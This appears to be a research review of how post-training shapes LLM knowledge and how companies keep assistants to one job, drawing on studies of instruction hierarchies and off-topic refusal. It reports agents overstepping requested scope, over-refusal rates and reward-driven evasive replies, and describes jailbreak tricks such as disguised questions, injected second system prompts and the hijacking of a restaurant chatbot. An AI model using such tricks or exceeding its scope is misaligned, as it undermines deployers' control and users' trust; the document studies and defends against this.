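| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | n/a | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | n/a | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | n/a | 4.54 |

Apertus is the clearest case. Its base model tended to get negated statements backwards even though its hidden states contained the right answer, and SFT fixed this completely. The Gemma base models are harder to interpret because they assigned little probability to either "True" or "False".

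On statements about a wide range of facts, the answers changed much less. OLMo 2's score rose from 1.79 to 1.84. OLMo 3's score fell from 1.61 to 1.34, and the score of a probe on its hidden states fell from 1.89 to 1.64. Since both got worse, OLMo 3 may have lost some of the information itself, or at least a form of it that a simple probe can find.

Intermediate versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus show that the decline came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the models learned to imitate example replies, and that preference training added very little. On textbook summaries, Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 during SFT and then stayed near zero through reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. OLMo 2 followed much the same course.

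Copying hidden states between the base and SFT versions helps to locate the change. At layer 16 of 32, giving base Apertus the SFT model's states for the text left its judgement unchanged at 0.43, but giving it the states for the question that followed lowered its judgement to −0.42. So by the middle of the network, the two versions differed in how they used the text to answer the question. When OLMo 2 judged negated statements, however, the SFT model's states for the statement alone produced 82 per cent of the improvement at layer 12, so SFT had also changed how the model represented the statement.

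The study also tested whether a small amount of data could change the answers. It fine-tuned base OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, plus about 2,000 news texts labelled as human or AI. The table compares correct labels with random ones.

| Test texts | d′ with random labels | d′ with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| News from the same source as the training texts | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 |
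| Textbook summaries | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | −0.21 | −0.58 |

After training, probes could identify authorship from the model's hidden states about as well as before, so the labels had mainly trained the model to use information that was already there. The training made the model worse at judging chat messages, because features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chat. Someone who looked only at the chat scores might have concluded that the training had removed information from the model.

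This experiment doesn't explain why the official post-training made authorship judgements worse, because training on the 20,000 ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline. A search of the official SFT data for OLMo 2 found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false and none to judge whether an AI had written a text. That fits the idea that post-training improves the kinds of judgement it includes examples of, but it is only a correlation.

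### What more training can add

If post-training taught only style, a few examples should be enough. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing amounts of data for mathematics, programming, multi-step questions and instruction following. Performance kept rising, following a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

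where P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each case. If b were 5, for instance, doubling the data would raise accuracy by about 15 per cent of its previous value. Such a curve can't continue forever, since accuracy stops at 100 per cent, but it had not levelled off after a few hundred examples.

On mathematics and multi-step questions, the team found that improvements in style did level off. Formatting errors had largely stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data.

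They also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and the other on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the mathematics version 46.5 per cent. Yet GPT-4o rated the LIMA version's replies to those problems better 84.4 per cent of the time, and the mathematics version's only 0.24 per cent. An assistant's style can evidently hide a large difference in ability, at least from an AI judge. The early evidence for the hypothesis relied on similar comparisons of chat replies.

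These results are evidence against the claim that post-training adds no capability, but they are weaker evidence on whether it teaches the model new facts. They also fit the account given by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, since reaching a higher score may take a longer program. A model may also contain the pieces of a method but need many examples before it combines them reliably.

Another experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended. The base model answered 8 per cent of the direct questions correctly, while a version fine-tuned on multi-step questions, with no information about the events, answered 32 per cent correctly. Fine-tuning could not have supplied those facts, so the tuned model must have guessed better or made better use of something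 it already had. When the team then taught both models about the events, the fine-tuned version learned and used the new facts better.

The effect also depends on the training method. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference methods to three small models that already followed instructions. They measured how easily a probe could tell preferred replies from rejected ones. PPO left this about the same, GRPO made it easier, and DPO made it harder in two of the models. Another method, ORPO, which combines SFT with a penalty on rejected replies, cut Llama 3.2 3B's score on a chat benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12. Findings about post-training from one model and one method may therefore not hold for others.

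Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it less accurate about others. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues first estimated which facts a model knew by asking it each question several times with different example prompts. They then fine-tuned it on question-and-answer pairs, varying the share of unfamiliar facts. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including ones about facts it had known before. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm, because by then the model had learned most of the familiar examples but few of the unfamiliar ones.

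One explanation is that training on an unfamiliar fact also teaches the model to produce a confident answer when nothing in its weights supports one, and that habit can carry over to other questions. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, but the same thing could happen at the start of RLHF if the people writing example replies include facts that the base model never learned.

### What a deployer can infer

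If a bank trains a general assistant to answer only questions about accounts and cards, the assistant will probably retain most of what its base model learned about chemistry, law or football. It may stop offering that knowledge and refuse when customers ask for it. Its refusals would look the same whether or not it still had the knowledge, but evidence from inside these models suggests that it usually does.

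For the same reason, a poor answer within the assistant's own subject is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Before concluding that a fact is missing, the bank can ask again without hinting at an answer, reword the question or put a few solved examples in the prompt. If the base model never learned the fact, as with last month's fees, supplying the document in the prompt is safer than fine-tuning on it. Some training recipes lower general ability, so the bank would also benefit from running the same tests before and after any further training.

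The bank should be most careful with information that must never reach a customer. Training the assistant not to mention a fact leaves that fact in the weights, and a different prompt or a small amount of further training may lead the assistant to reveal it. The bank should therefore keep confidential records out of the training data.

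## How is a general assistant held to one job?

A bank that wants its assistant to discuss only accounts and cards has to set that limit itself, because general RLHF doesn't set one. Raters usually compare replies to a request without knowing where the assistant will work. If a user asks for a soup recipe, a good recipe is plainly better than "I can only help with banking", and a reward model trained on such choices will score the recipe higher. The bank adds its system prompt only after this training.

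Yunis, Huo and colleagues noted in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024) that models with alignment training still answered any question, relevant or not, and that shopping bots were giving people coding advice. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, explicitly makes answering the default, and a model should refuse only when a rule or an instruction with enough authority requires it.

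An assistant that keeps to its limits may also lose some approval. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini to give a developer's instructions priority over a user's. Its score on conflicts between the two rose from 0.83 to 0.95, while its score on a style measure meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. This is only indirect evidence about raters, because the style measure was part of a check on ordinary abilities and the fall may have nothing to do with refusals.

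### Ranking instructions by their source

A language model reads the bank's instructions and the customer's message as one sequence of tokens, with markers that show who wrote each part. The bank's limit holds only if the model learns that the bank's part outranks the customer's. Guo and colleagues credit this idea to Wallace and colleagues, who proposed training models on an "instruction hierarchy" in 2024. In the original version, the system message ranked highest, followed by the user's message and then the output of tools such as a search engine. If the system message says not to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse.

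OpenAI later added a developer level between system and user. In its scheme, system messages come only from OpenAI, so the bank's system prompt counts as a developer message. The order of priority is now system, developer, user, tool.

Guo and colleagues define the rule with sets. Start with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and take the roles in order of authority. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy role i's instructions, then

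Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some reply is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose a bank's prompt limits the assistant to accounts and cards. If a customer asks for the card fees in rhyme, the model can comply, because a rhyming list of fees satisfies both the bank and the customer. If the customer asks for a soup recipe, no reply can satisfy both, so the model should set aside the customer's request and choose among the replies that the bank allows.

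System prompts are often less explicit than that. In one example from the Model Spec, a developer writes only that the assistant is an agent for a recipe app and provides recipes and culinary advice, and a user asks it for the latest sports news. Taken literally, the two instructions don't conflict, because the developer never prohibited sports, and the set rule would let the model follow both. OpenAI still wants it to decline and offer help with cooking, because answering would violate "the spirit of the developer's instructions". The model has to infer a prohibition from a job description while also following a general default of not refusing. Sports news is easy to rule out, but it is much harder to tell whether the job covers which wine to serve with the dish, or whether the dish suits someone with diabetes. A ranking of instructions can't settle whether such a question conflicts with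 the developer's instructions.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides its guidance into hard rules, which developers and users can't change, and defaults, which they can. A developer can therefore limit an assistant to recipes but can't remove its safety rules. OpenAI says that its released models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind a new version or accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and models in real use meet situations that training didn't cover. A model may also give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. Claude's good conduct in chat, for example, did not carry over to tool use.

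#### How a model learns the ranking

In the GPT-5 Mini experiment, each training task had a higher-priority message with a simple rule, such as writing only valid JSON (a data format) or keeping a PIN secret. Another model wrote a lower-priority message meant to make GPT-5 Mini break the rule. It tested the message on the current version of GPT-5 Mini, received the result, and revised the message, up to a fixed number of attempts. A short Python program then checked whether GPT-5 Mini's replies obeyed the rule, and reinforcement learning rewarded the ones that did. Human preference played no direct part in this reward.

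A model could do well on many such tasks by refusing whenever it saw a password. The team therefore added harmless requests that an attacker had reworded to look forbidden, and counted a refusal as a failure. On held-out tasks that tested for this over-refusal, the score rose from 0.79 to 1.00. On a test from another source, the score barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.90.

Obedience to the higher-priority instruction rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent on average across 16 benchmarks. When people adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent, so about one attack in eight still succeeded. The team left out tasks that a short program can't grade objectively, such as deciding whether a wine question belongs in a recipe app. The results are therefore strong evidence that the model obeys clear rules better, but little evidence of how well it judges where a topic ends.

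Researchers have tried several other ways to teach the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses SFT and DPO data for five levels, so the model must rank ten pairs of levels correctly. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt, and reinforcement learning rewarded a model for reasoning about how the user and system prompts were related. The model should reject only the conflicting part of a request, so a customer who asks a bank's assistant to explain a charge and write a poem should still get the explanation.

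*HIPO* (2026) scores obedience to the system prompt and usefulness to the user separately. It maximises usefulness subject to a required level of obedience, and adjusts the weight on obedience during training to meet that requirement. If the two scores were instead added with fixed weights, a very useful reply could make up for breaking a rule, which would be a problem for a business such as a bank. Even so, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites recent evaluations in which commercial models gave too much weight to the user's request.

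### Training on planted distractions

Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) worked on the more ordinary case of a customer who goes off topic. For *CantTalkAboutThis*, they had GPT-4 Turbo invent 60 situations in each of nine fields, including health, travel and banking, and write detailed instructions for an assistant in each situation. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote two conversations per situation that stayed on topic, 1,080 in all, and five distractions for each conversation. In the training data, the assistant responds to every distraction with a stock apology, saying it can only answer questions related to the scenario.

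The team fine-tuned a 43-billion-parameter model that had already been through general alignment training, and held out all the banking conversations for the test. They also made a version of the data with Mixtral, an open model. The table shows results on distractions written by GPT-4 Turbo and on 100 written by two dialogue-systems experts for 20 of the banking conversations.

| Distractions written by | Extra training data | Distractions refused (%) | Refusals that were correct (%) | On-topic messages answered (%) |
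|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 22.9 | 64.2 | 97.5 |
| | From GPT-4 Turbo | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| | From Mixtral | 99.8 | 88.5 | 97.5 |
| Experts | None | 10.1 | 62.5 | 99.1 |
| | From GPT-4 Turbo | 74.7 | 96.1 | 99.5 |
| | From Mixtral | 94.9 | 80.3 | 96.7 |

About a thousand conversations were enough to teach a habit that carried over to a field not covered in training. The starting figure of 22.9 per cent may slightly overstate the original problem because the scoring relied on finding the stock apology or similar phrases. A model that steered the customer back to banking in its own words could have been counted as going along with the distraction.

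The experts' distractions were harder because they stayed closer to the conversation. After an assistant confirms a flight to Miami, a request for a good book is obviously off topic, but a question about the best beaches near Miami sounds like a natural next step. About two thirds of the synthetic distractions broke the rule on which topics the assistant could discuss. Only a third of the experts' did, and the rest mostly broke other instructions, such as those on the conversation's order or tone. GPT-4 Turbo caught 74.0 per cent of its own distractions and 52.5 per cent of the experts'.

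The model trained on Mixtral's data caught far more of the experts' distractions, but it also wrongly refused 3.3 per cent of on-topic messages, up from 0.5 per cent. Because on-topic messages were much more common than distractions, about one refusal in five was a mistake. Some of the "distractions" Mixtral produced were on topic. The team filtered out many of these, but any that remained could have taught the model to refuse too readily.

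Learning to refuse distractions did not make the assistant less useful in general. When the team added these conversations to the alignment data for a 15-billion-parameter model, its score on a general chat benchmark rose from 7.26 to 7.42.

### Which refusals should the model practise?

The Nvidia data included distractions from many fields. A company with less varied data needs to know whether a model that learns to refuse maths problems will also refuse a request for a recipe. Yunis and colleagues, at IBM, tested this by training a model to accept some kinds of task and refuse others, then trying it on kinds not included in its training. They usually trained on up to 2,048 examples to accept and 2,048 to refuse.

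The simplest method was a system prompt that named the permitted tasks and gave "I cannot answer that" as the reply to everything else. The other methods also used this prompt. SFT trained the model to answer permitted requests correctly and give the stock refusal to the rest. DPO paired the same two replies and trained the model to prefer the correct answer for permitted requests and the refusal for all others.

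Another method left the language model unchanged and used a probe on the hidden states from every layer to decide whether to let a request through. "Circuit breakers", which other researchers had developed to block dangerous requests, changed the hidden states themselves. Training aimed to keep the hidden states for wanted requests as they were and to turn those for unwanted requests at right angles to their original direction, which turns the replies to unwanted requests into gibberish. One such model, asked for a letter to a younger self, wrote "TV" over and over. A company using the method would therefore have to detect the gibberish and show the customer something else.

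The table shows results for Mistral 7B Instruct when it had to accept six kinds of classification and writing task, including judging the sentiment of reviews, summarising, and writing stories. The examples it had to refuse in training were school maths problems and requests to work out the result of a described program. The task score runs from 0 to 1 and measures accuracy or overlap with a reference answer.

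| Method | Task score | Wanted requests refused (%) | Familiar irrelevant requests refused (%) | Unfamiliar irrelevant requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.25 | 10 | 70 | 42 |
| SFT | 0.46 | 1 | 95 | 28 |
| DPO | 0.21 | 1 | 100 | 54 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.25 | 10 | 100 | 79 |
| SFT, then circuit breakers | 0.46 | 7 | 100 | 54 |
| Probe | n/a | 19 | 100 | 91 |

The SFT model refused fewer unfamiliar requests than the model given only the prompt. A likely reason is that it could satisfy its training by refusing anything that resembled maths or a program and answering everything else. The unfamiliar requests were questions and general instructions, such as writing a recipe, which probably looked more like the tasks it had learned to do. The results varied widely between kinds of task, so small differences in the last column mean little.

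When the team swapped the accepted and refused tasks, the model had to accept maths and programming, and the examples it learned to refuse came from six kinds of task instead of two. It then refused 52 per cent of unfamiliar requests with SFT and 78 per cent with DPO. The accepted tasks had also changed, so the more varied refusals may not be the only cause of these results.

A cleaner experiment kept sentiment analysis as the only wanted task and drew the same number of refused examples from more kinds of task. SFT improved greatly with more variety, while circuit breakers did relatively well with little variety. The quantity of data mattered less, and most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples. The refused examples supply the contrast that was missing when OpenAI rewarded the Nerdy personality. They have to vary for the model to learn the limits of its job instead of a short list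 of banned subjects.

The refusal examples used in training are also worth extending to near misses, which are requests that fall just outside the job. Yunis and colleagues tried to limit a model to summarising news and have it refuse other kinds of summary. All the training-based methods did well when the refusal examples included those other summaries, but several did worse without them. This suggests training a bank's assistant to refuse questions about tax or another bank's mortgages, as well as requests for poems.

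#### What refusing well can cost

A method that refuses more irrelevant requests can still be the worse choice if it also refuses more proper ones. Suppose a service receives 900 proper requests and 100 that are irrelevant in unfamiliar ways. At the rates in the table, the SFT model would refuse 9 proper requests and answer 72 irrelevant ones, while the probe would refuse 171 proper requests and answer 9 irrelevant ones. Answering an irrelevant request usually does a bank less harm than preventing a customer from reporting a stolen card, so the bank might reasonably prefer the SFT model despite its poor score on unfamiliar requests.

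Performance on the wanted tasks can suffer too. DPO lowered the task score from 0.25 to 0.21. SFT nearly doubled it, but SFT also trained the model on reference answers to the same kinds of task, so the gain doesn't show that learning to refuse improved the model. In the maths and programming version, the model refused 26 per cent of wanted requests after SFT followed by circuit breakers, but none after SFT alone.

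Customers can also get around the training. Yunis and colleagues tried tricks such as placing a permitted exchange before the irrelevant request, or adding a second system prompt inside the user's message. Circuit breakers and probes generally resisted these tricks better than SFT or a prompt alone, but none of the methods came close to stopping them all. The models tested were small ones from 2023 and 2024, and newer models do better even before extra training. On OpenAI's own test, GPT-5 Mini resolved 83 per cent of developer–user conflicts correctly before OpenAI trained it further.

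### A support agent that can pass the customer on

In both 2024 studies, off-topic exchanges end with a refusal, but a customer who changes the subject may still need help. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can send such customers elsewhere. The technology company T-Tech built it to answer questions about a bank's referral programmes, in which customers earn a bonus for inviting a friend.

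The agent ends each turn by answering, asking a question, handing the conversation to a human operator, or returning the customer to the general support system. It should return the customer to general support when they have moved to an unrelated topic. Its seven tools can look up referral records and search a small knowledge base, but they can't change anything in the customer's account. The software therefore limits what the agent can do even if the model misjudges a request.

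#### Operators' replies as evidence

Human operators had already answered thousands of similar questions, but they can see records that the agent can't. If a model is trained to imitate answers like "your bonus will arrive on Friday" without access to the payment date, it learns to make up dates. Gekhman and colleagues found that SFT on facts a model doesn't know carries the same risk.

T-Tech used a checking agent based on GPT-5.2 to split 2,760 operator replies into 8,680 factual claims and compare each claim with the knowledge base and the available customer records. The agent fully verified 74.8 per cent of the claims. Only 54.8 per cent of the replies had no unresolved claim or question. The true share of supported claims is probably somewhat higher, because the agent was instructed to err on the side of suspicion and about a third of its warnings in a sample of 100 were false alarms.

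Editors and developers used the unresolved claims to find missing rules and build better tools. The verified claims became a partial answer key for training. T-Tech also removed unsupported claims from the operators' replies and used the rewritten replies for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but the resulting agent addressed the customer's need in only 55.2 per cent of cases. An agent trained by SFT on selected examples from GPT-5.5 did so in 80.4 per cent of cases and became the baseline.

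#### The reward

The team trained Qwen3.6 27B with GRPO on 4,270 past conversations. For replies that contained text, the reward was

R = min(1, p · (0.3 + 0.7c) + 0.2pq) · w_rule · w_traj

Here p is factual precision, or how well the evidence the agent retrieved supports the claims in its reply. The coverage score c reflects how many of the operator's verified claims the reply includes, adjusted for whether it meets the customer's need. The term q is the fraction of the relevant knowledge-base sections that the agent looked up. The last two factors lower the reward when the agent breaks service rules and when its output is too long or malformed.

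An earlier version used the F1 score, 2pc/(p + c), instead of p · (0.3 + 0.7c). The table compares the two formulas on invented replies, assuming the agent looked up everything it needed and incurred no penalties.

| Reply | p | c | Reward with F1 | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and fully supported | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fully supported, but covers half the verified claims | 1 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
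| Covers every verified claim, but only half supported overall | 0.5 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Fully supported, but covers none of the verified claims | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

F1 treats precision and coverage as equally important, so a complete reply full of unsupported additions still earns a good reward. The final formula penalises such additions more heavily and gives some credit for a true reply that differs from the operator's. In T-Tech's tests, this change lowered the hallucination rate from 17.2 to 12.3 per cent.

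Each part of the reward has an obvious flaw when used alone. When only the coverage of verified claims was rewarded, the agent met the customer's need 86.8 per cent of the time but hallucinated in 76.7 per cent of its answers. Rewarding only precision cut hallucinations to 24.8 per cent of answers, but the agent then met the need only 61.8 per cent of the time, partly because a short or evasive reply contains few claims that can be wrong.

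Even when a claim is supported, the agent sometimes shouldn't make it. An invited friend, for example, must not learn how much the inviter will earn, even if the figure is in the records. To catch such errors, support-quality specialists reviewed 674 of the agent's answers. Among other errors, they found that it confused the inviter with the friend, left out the payment date and ignored a customer's frustration. The team turned the findings into 14 yes-or-no checks and kept ten that flagged the agent often and significantly more than they flagged human operators. With penalties based on these ten checks and on missing the customer's need, the share of outcomes that addressed that need (intent match) rose from 60.5 to 70.5 per cent, and hallucinations fell from 12.3 to 8.1 per cent.

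Model judges and a few automatic checks computed this reward. No human rater scored or compared the replies that GRPO learned from, so this isn't RLHF in the classic sense. People shaped the reward less directly. Operators wrote the reference replies, and specialists identified the errors to penalise.

#### Fewer inventions, and a lower score for meeting the need

The main offline test used 500 conversations that T-Tech's previous bot had passed to a human. A GPT-5.5 judge flagged a text answer as a hallucination if it contained an unsupported claim, distorted the evidence or broke a rule about what the agent should say. Another GPT-5.5 judge measured intent match.

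| Model | Requests given a text answer (%) | Hallucinations, among text answers (%) | Intent match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B, untuned | 72.3 | 68.6 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7 | 17.5 | 86.0 |
| SFT | 60.2 | 13.6 | 80.4 |
| GRPO, operator style | 78.2 | 23.5 | 72.4 |
| GRPO, final | 88.9 | 8.6 | 71.5 |

The hallucination rates cover only text answers, and the models answered different shares of the requests. Out of every 100 conversations, the untuned model gave about 50 flagged answers and 23 clean ones. The SFT model gave 8 flagged and 52 clean, and the final GRPO agent gave 8 flagged and 81 clean. Compared with SFT, reinforcement learning increased the number of clean answers without increasing the number of flagged ones.

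Tuning lowered intent match from 89.0 to 71.5 per cent, which is a real loss on this measure, but the untuned model's score overstates how well it met customers' needs. The intent judge doesn't check facts, so an invented payment date can count as meeting the customer's need. Training with the coverage-only reward also produced high intent match and many hallucinations.

The exact hallucination rates also depend on the judge. Kimi K3, a model from another developer, flagged only 4.5 per cent of the SFT agent's answers and 1.5 per cent of the final agent's. All four judges the team tried ranked the two agents in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than either figure.

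#### When the agent copies the operators' style

T-Tech also trained a variant to match how operators structure and phrase their answers. The team grouped conversations into 15 types, each with a reference answer, and a judge scored replies on their order, level of detail and tone. In the reward, the team replaced coverage with a mix of this style score and a score for meeting the customer's need.

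The variant hallucinated in 23.5 per cent of its answers, nearly three times the rate of the final agent. Style caused only part of that gap, because the final agent's reward also had several other improvements. The closest comparison is an earlier agent whose reward had the same retrieval bonus and rule penalty but used coverage instead of style. That agent hallucinated in 17.2 per cent of its answers.

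In comparisons against the model answers, a judge preferred the style variant to the final agent 74.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties. But with real customers, the style variant closed 78.6 per cent of conversations without an operator, while the final agent closed 84.4 per cent. Sounding like a good operator did not reliably indicate doing the job well. Raghavendra and colleagues found the same problem when a judge preferred the replies of a model that got most of its mathematics wrong.

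#### Results with real customers

In an eight-day randomised test with about 17,500 conversations in each group, 80.8 per cent of conversations with the new agent were closed without a human operator, compared with 63.3 per cent with the old bot. Operator time per customer was 30.4 per cent lower with the agent. Fewer customers contacted support again within 48 hours (28.9 per cent, compared with 34.1 per cent), which matters because some conversations close when the customer gives up. Specialists reviewed interactions from both groups and found errors in 9.3 per cent of the agent's and 25.9 per cent of the bot's.

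The old bot followed a fixed tree of questions and prewritten answers, so the test compares two whole systems and can't show how much the reward contributed. In an earlier trial, the SFT agent closed 82.2 per cent of conversations and the GRPO agent 84.4 per cent, against 63.3 per cent for the bot. Most of the gain in automation therefore came with the new design and SFT. Reinforcement learning made a bigger difference to accuracy, cutting critical errors from 3.1 per cent of reviewed conversations to 0.9 per cent. GPT-5.5 closed slightly more conversations, at 85.2 per cent, with no training by T-Tech, but the company wanted its own model to control costs and avoid depending on an outside supplier.

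### Choosing a plan before writing the reply

T-Tech's model decides what to do and writes the reply. *Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer service system for online shops that gives these jobs to separate models. An "expert" model picks up to five skills from a fixed list, and a customer service model writes a reply that carries them out. The list narrows the assistant's job at the planning stage, because the expert can't choose a skill the shop hasn't provided.

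The expert's reward compares its plan with a teacher model's plan and gives most weight to the skills the teacher listed first. If the teacher lists three skills, a plan that swaps the first two scores 0.84 out of 1, while a plan that leaves out the first scores 0.39. GPT-4 scores the customer service model's replies for quality, compliance with the rules and diversity. These rewards, like T-Tech's, come from models rather than people, even though the method's name includes the word "preference".

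The main measure, from 0 to 1, reflects whether a conversation completes its key tasks and how quickly. On one set of shopping conversations, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.745 before training, 0.836 after SFT, 0.858 after PPO and 0.924 with the new method. On a public benchmark that covers several kinds of service, the new method barely beat PPO (0.754 against 0.750). Removing the expert, a separate planner, from a 14-billion-parameter version lowered its score from 0.948 to 0.937 on the first set and from 0.851 to 0.802 on conversations from another shop, so the planner's benefit depends a good deal on the setting. All these scores come from offline tests, and T-Tech's style variant also did better in offline tests but not with real customers.

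## Why do tuned assistants still answer off-topic requests?

In March 2026, developers discovered that Pepper, the chatbot that takes orders for the restaurant chain Chipotle, would also answer difficult coding questions and write Python programs. According to *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* (Wright, 2026), one developer then worked out how Pepper's chat function communicated with its servers and turned it into a free language model that other software could use. Another connected Pepper to an open-source coding tool and called the result ChipotlAI Max. Chipotle quickly changed its system to stop this.

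Pepper runs on Amelia, a conversation system from the software company IPsoft. Downes (2026), in *ChipotlAI-Max*, quotes the project's page as adding "not Claude, not GPT". How the model behind Pepper was trained isn't public, so the case illustrates the problem but not its cause. To look for causes, researchers need assistants whose instructions they control.

### Twenty-one assistants with one job each

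In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including one for human resources, one for booking accommodation, and BankHelper, for questions about balances and cards. Each prompt described the job, listed what the assistant could and couldn't do, and supplied a stock refusal for everything else.

The team tested each assistant on 50 questions within its job, which three people had checked. It also asked 3,351 plain off-topic questions, all short multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as anatomy and world religions. It then had another model disguise the off-topic questions as part of the assistant's job without changing the answers.

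The overall score combines the share of in-scope questions answered, A, with R, the average of the refusal rates for plain and disguised questions:

score = 2AR / (A + R)

The score is the harmonic mean of A, the percentage of in-scope questions answered, and R, the average of the refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, and an assistant that answers everything or refuses everything scores zero. Llama 3.3 70B answered 99.62 per cent of in-scope questions. It refused 69.73 per cent of plain off-topic questions and 4.21 per cent of disguised ones, so R is 36.97. The score is 2 × 99.62 × 36.97 / 136.59, or about 54. An ordinary average of A and R would have given 68.

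The table shows results in English, in per cent.

| Model | In-scope answered | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
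| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.52 | 25.47 | 1.62 | 23.84 |

Plain off-topic questions test what a model does when a customer wanders off the subject, while disguised ones test whether it can resist an attack. By 2025 the best commercial models nearly always refused plain questions, at least with a detailed prompt, but GPT-5 failed to refuse more than a third of the disguised ones. Lei and colleagues also found other disguises that worked on GPT-5 and Claude Opus, so even a score of 97 doesn't mean that an assistant is secure.

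Answering one off-topic question can make an assistant more likely to answer others. With the human resources assistant, the team first asked a disguised question that the model was likely to answer, then asked other off-topic questions. Llama 3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6 to 53.0 per cent on plain questions and from 68.9 to 2.8 per cent on disguised ones. Mistral still refused 99.3 per cent of plain questions, but its refusal rate on disguised ones fell from 92.9 to 29.2 per cent. This is probably because the conversation now contained an example of the assistant answering an off-topic question, and language models tend to continue patterns in the preceding text.

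Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. All five Qwen3 models that can run with or without reasoning scored lower with it. The 32-billion-parameter model fell from 71.6 to 34.2. At two other sizes, the reasoning versions scored higher, with 88.6 against 65.1 at 30 billion parameters and 78.7 against 50.9 at 4 billion. But those versions were trained separately, so the difference may come from their training rather than the reasoning.

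### A job description is a weak limit

The clearest evidence about causes comes from an experiment in which Lei and colleagues changed only the system prompt. They added each prompt's eight parts one at a time. The table shows the results for two models as percentages.

| Parts of the prompt included | Llama 3.3: plain off-topic refused | Llama 3.3: in-scope answered | Mistral 24B: plain off-topic refused | Mistral 24B: in-scope answered |
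|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short job description | 18.4 | 99.5 | 88.9 | 90.6 |
| + role and permitted tasks | 19.6 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 87.0 |
| + forbidden tasks | 32.6 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 87.5 |
| + rules for resisting manipulation | 73.5 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 82.4 |
| + stock refusal | 84.6 | 97.1 | 99.9 | 78.0 |
| + examples and summary | 70.7 | 96.3 | 99.9 | 71.7 |

When its prompt contained only a job description and a list of permitted tasks, Llama 3.3 still answered about four out of five off-topic questions. The biggest improvement came when the prompt added rules for resisting manipulation, which in BankHelper's case also tell the assistant to stay strictly within its listed subjects. Llama evidently needed an explicit instruction to refuse other requests, while Mistral stayed on topic with much less instruction. The prompts also became longer as they became more explicit, so the experiment can't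 fully separate the effects of length and explicitness.

More recent work on agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, supports the same conclusion. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested three coding agents on 128 tasks each and reports that Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code ended 13, 54 and 24 of them, respectively, with changes outside the scope of the request. When the requests stated the scope explicitly, none of the agents did.

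Agents sometimes cross an explicit limit when a task gives them a reason to. In *ScopeBench* (2026), eight models kept to their stated limits in 34.4 to 86.7 per cent of runs. More capable models weren't reliably better at staying within scope, although Claude Opus 4.8 was both more capable than Sonnet 4.6 and more likely to do so. These agents were deciding which actions they were allowed to take, which may differ from deciding which questions to answer.

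### What training may contribute

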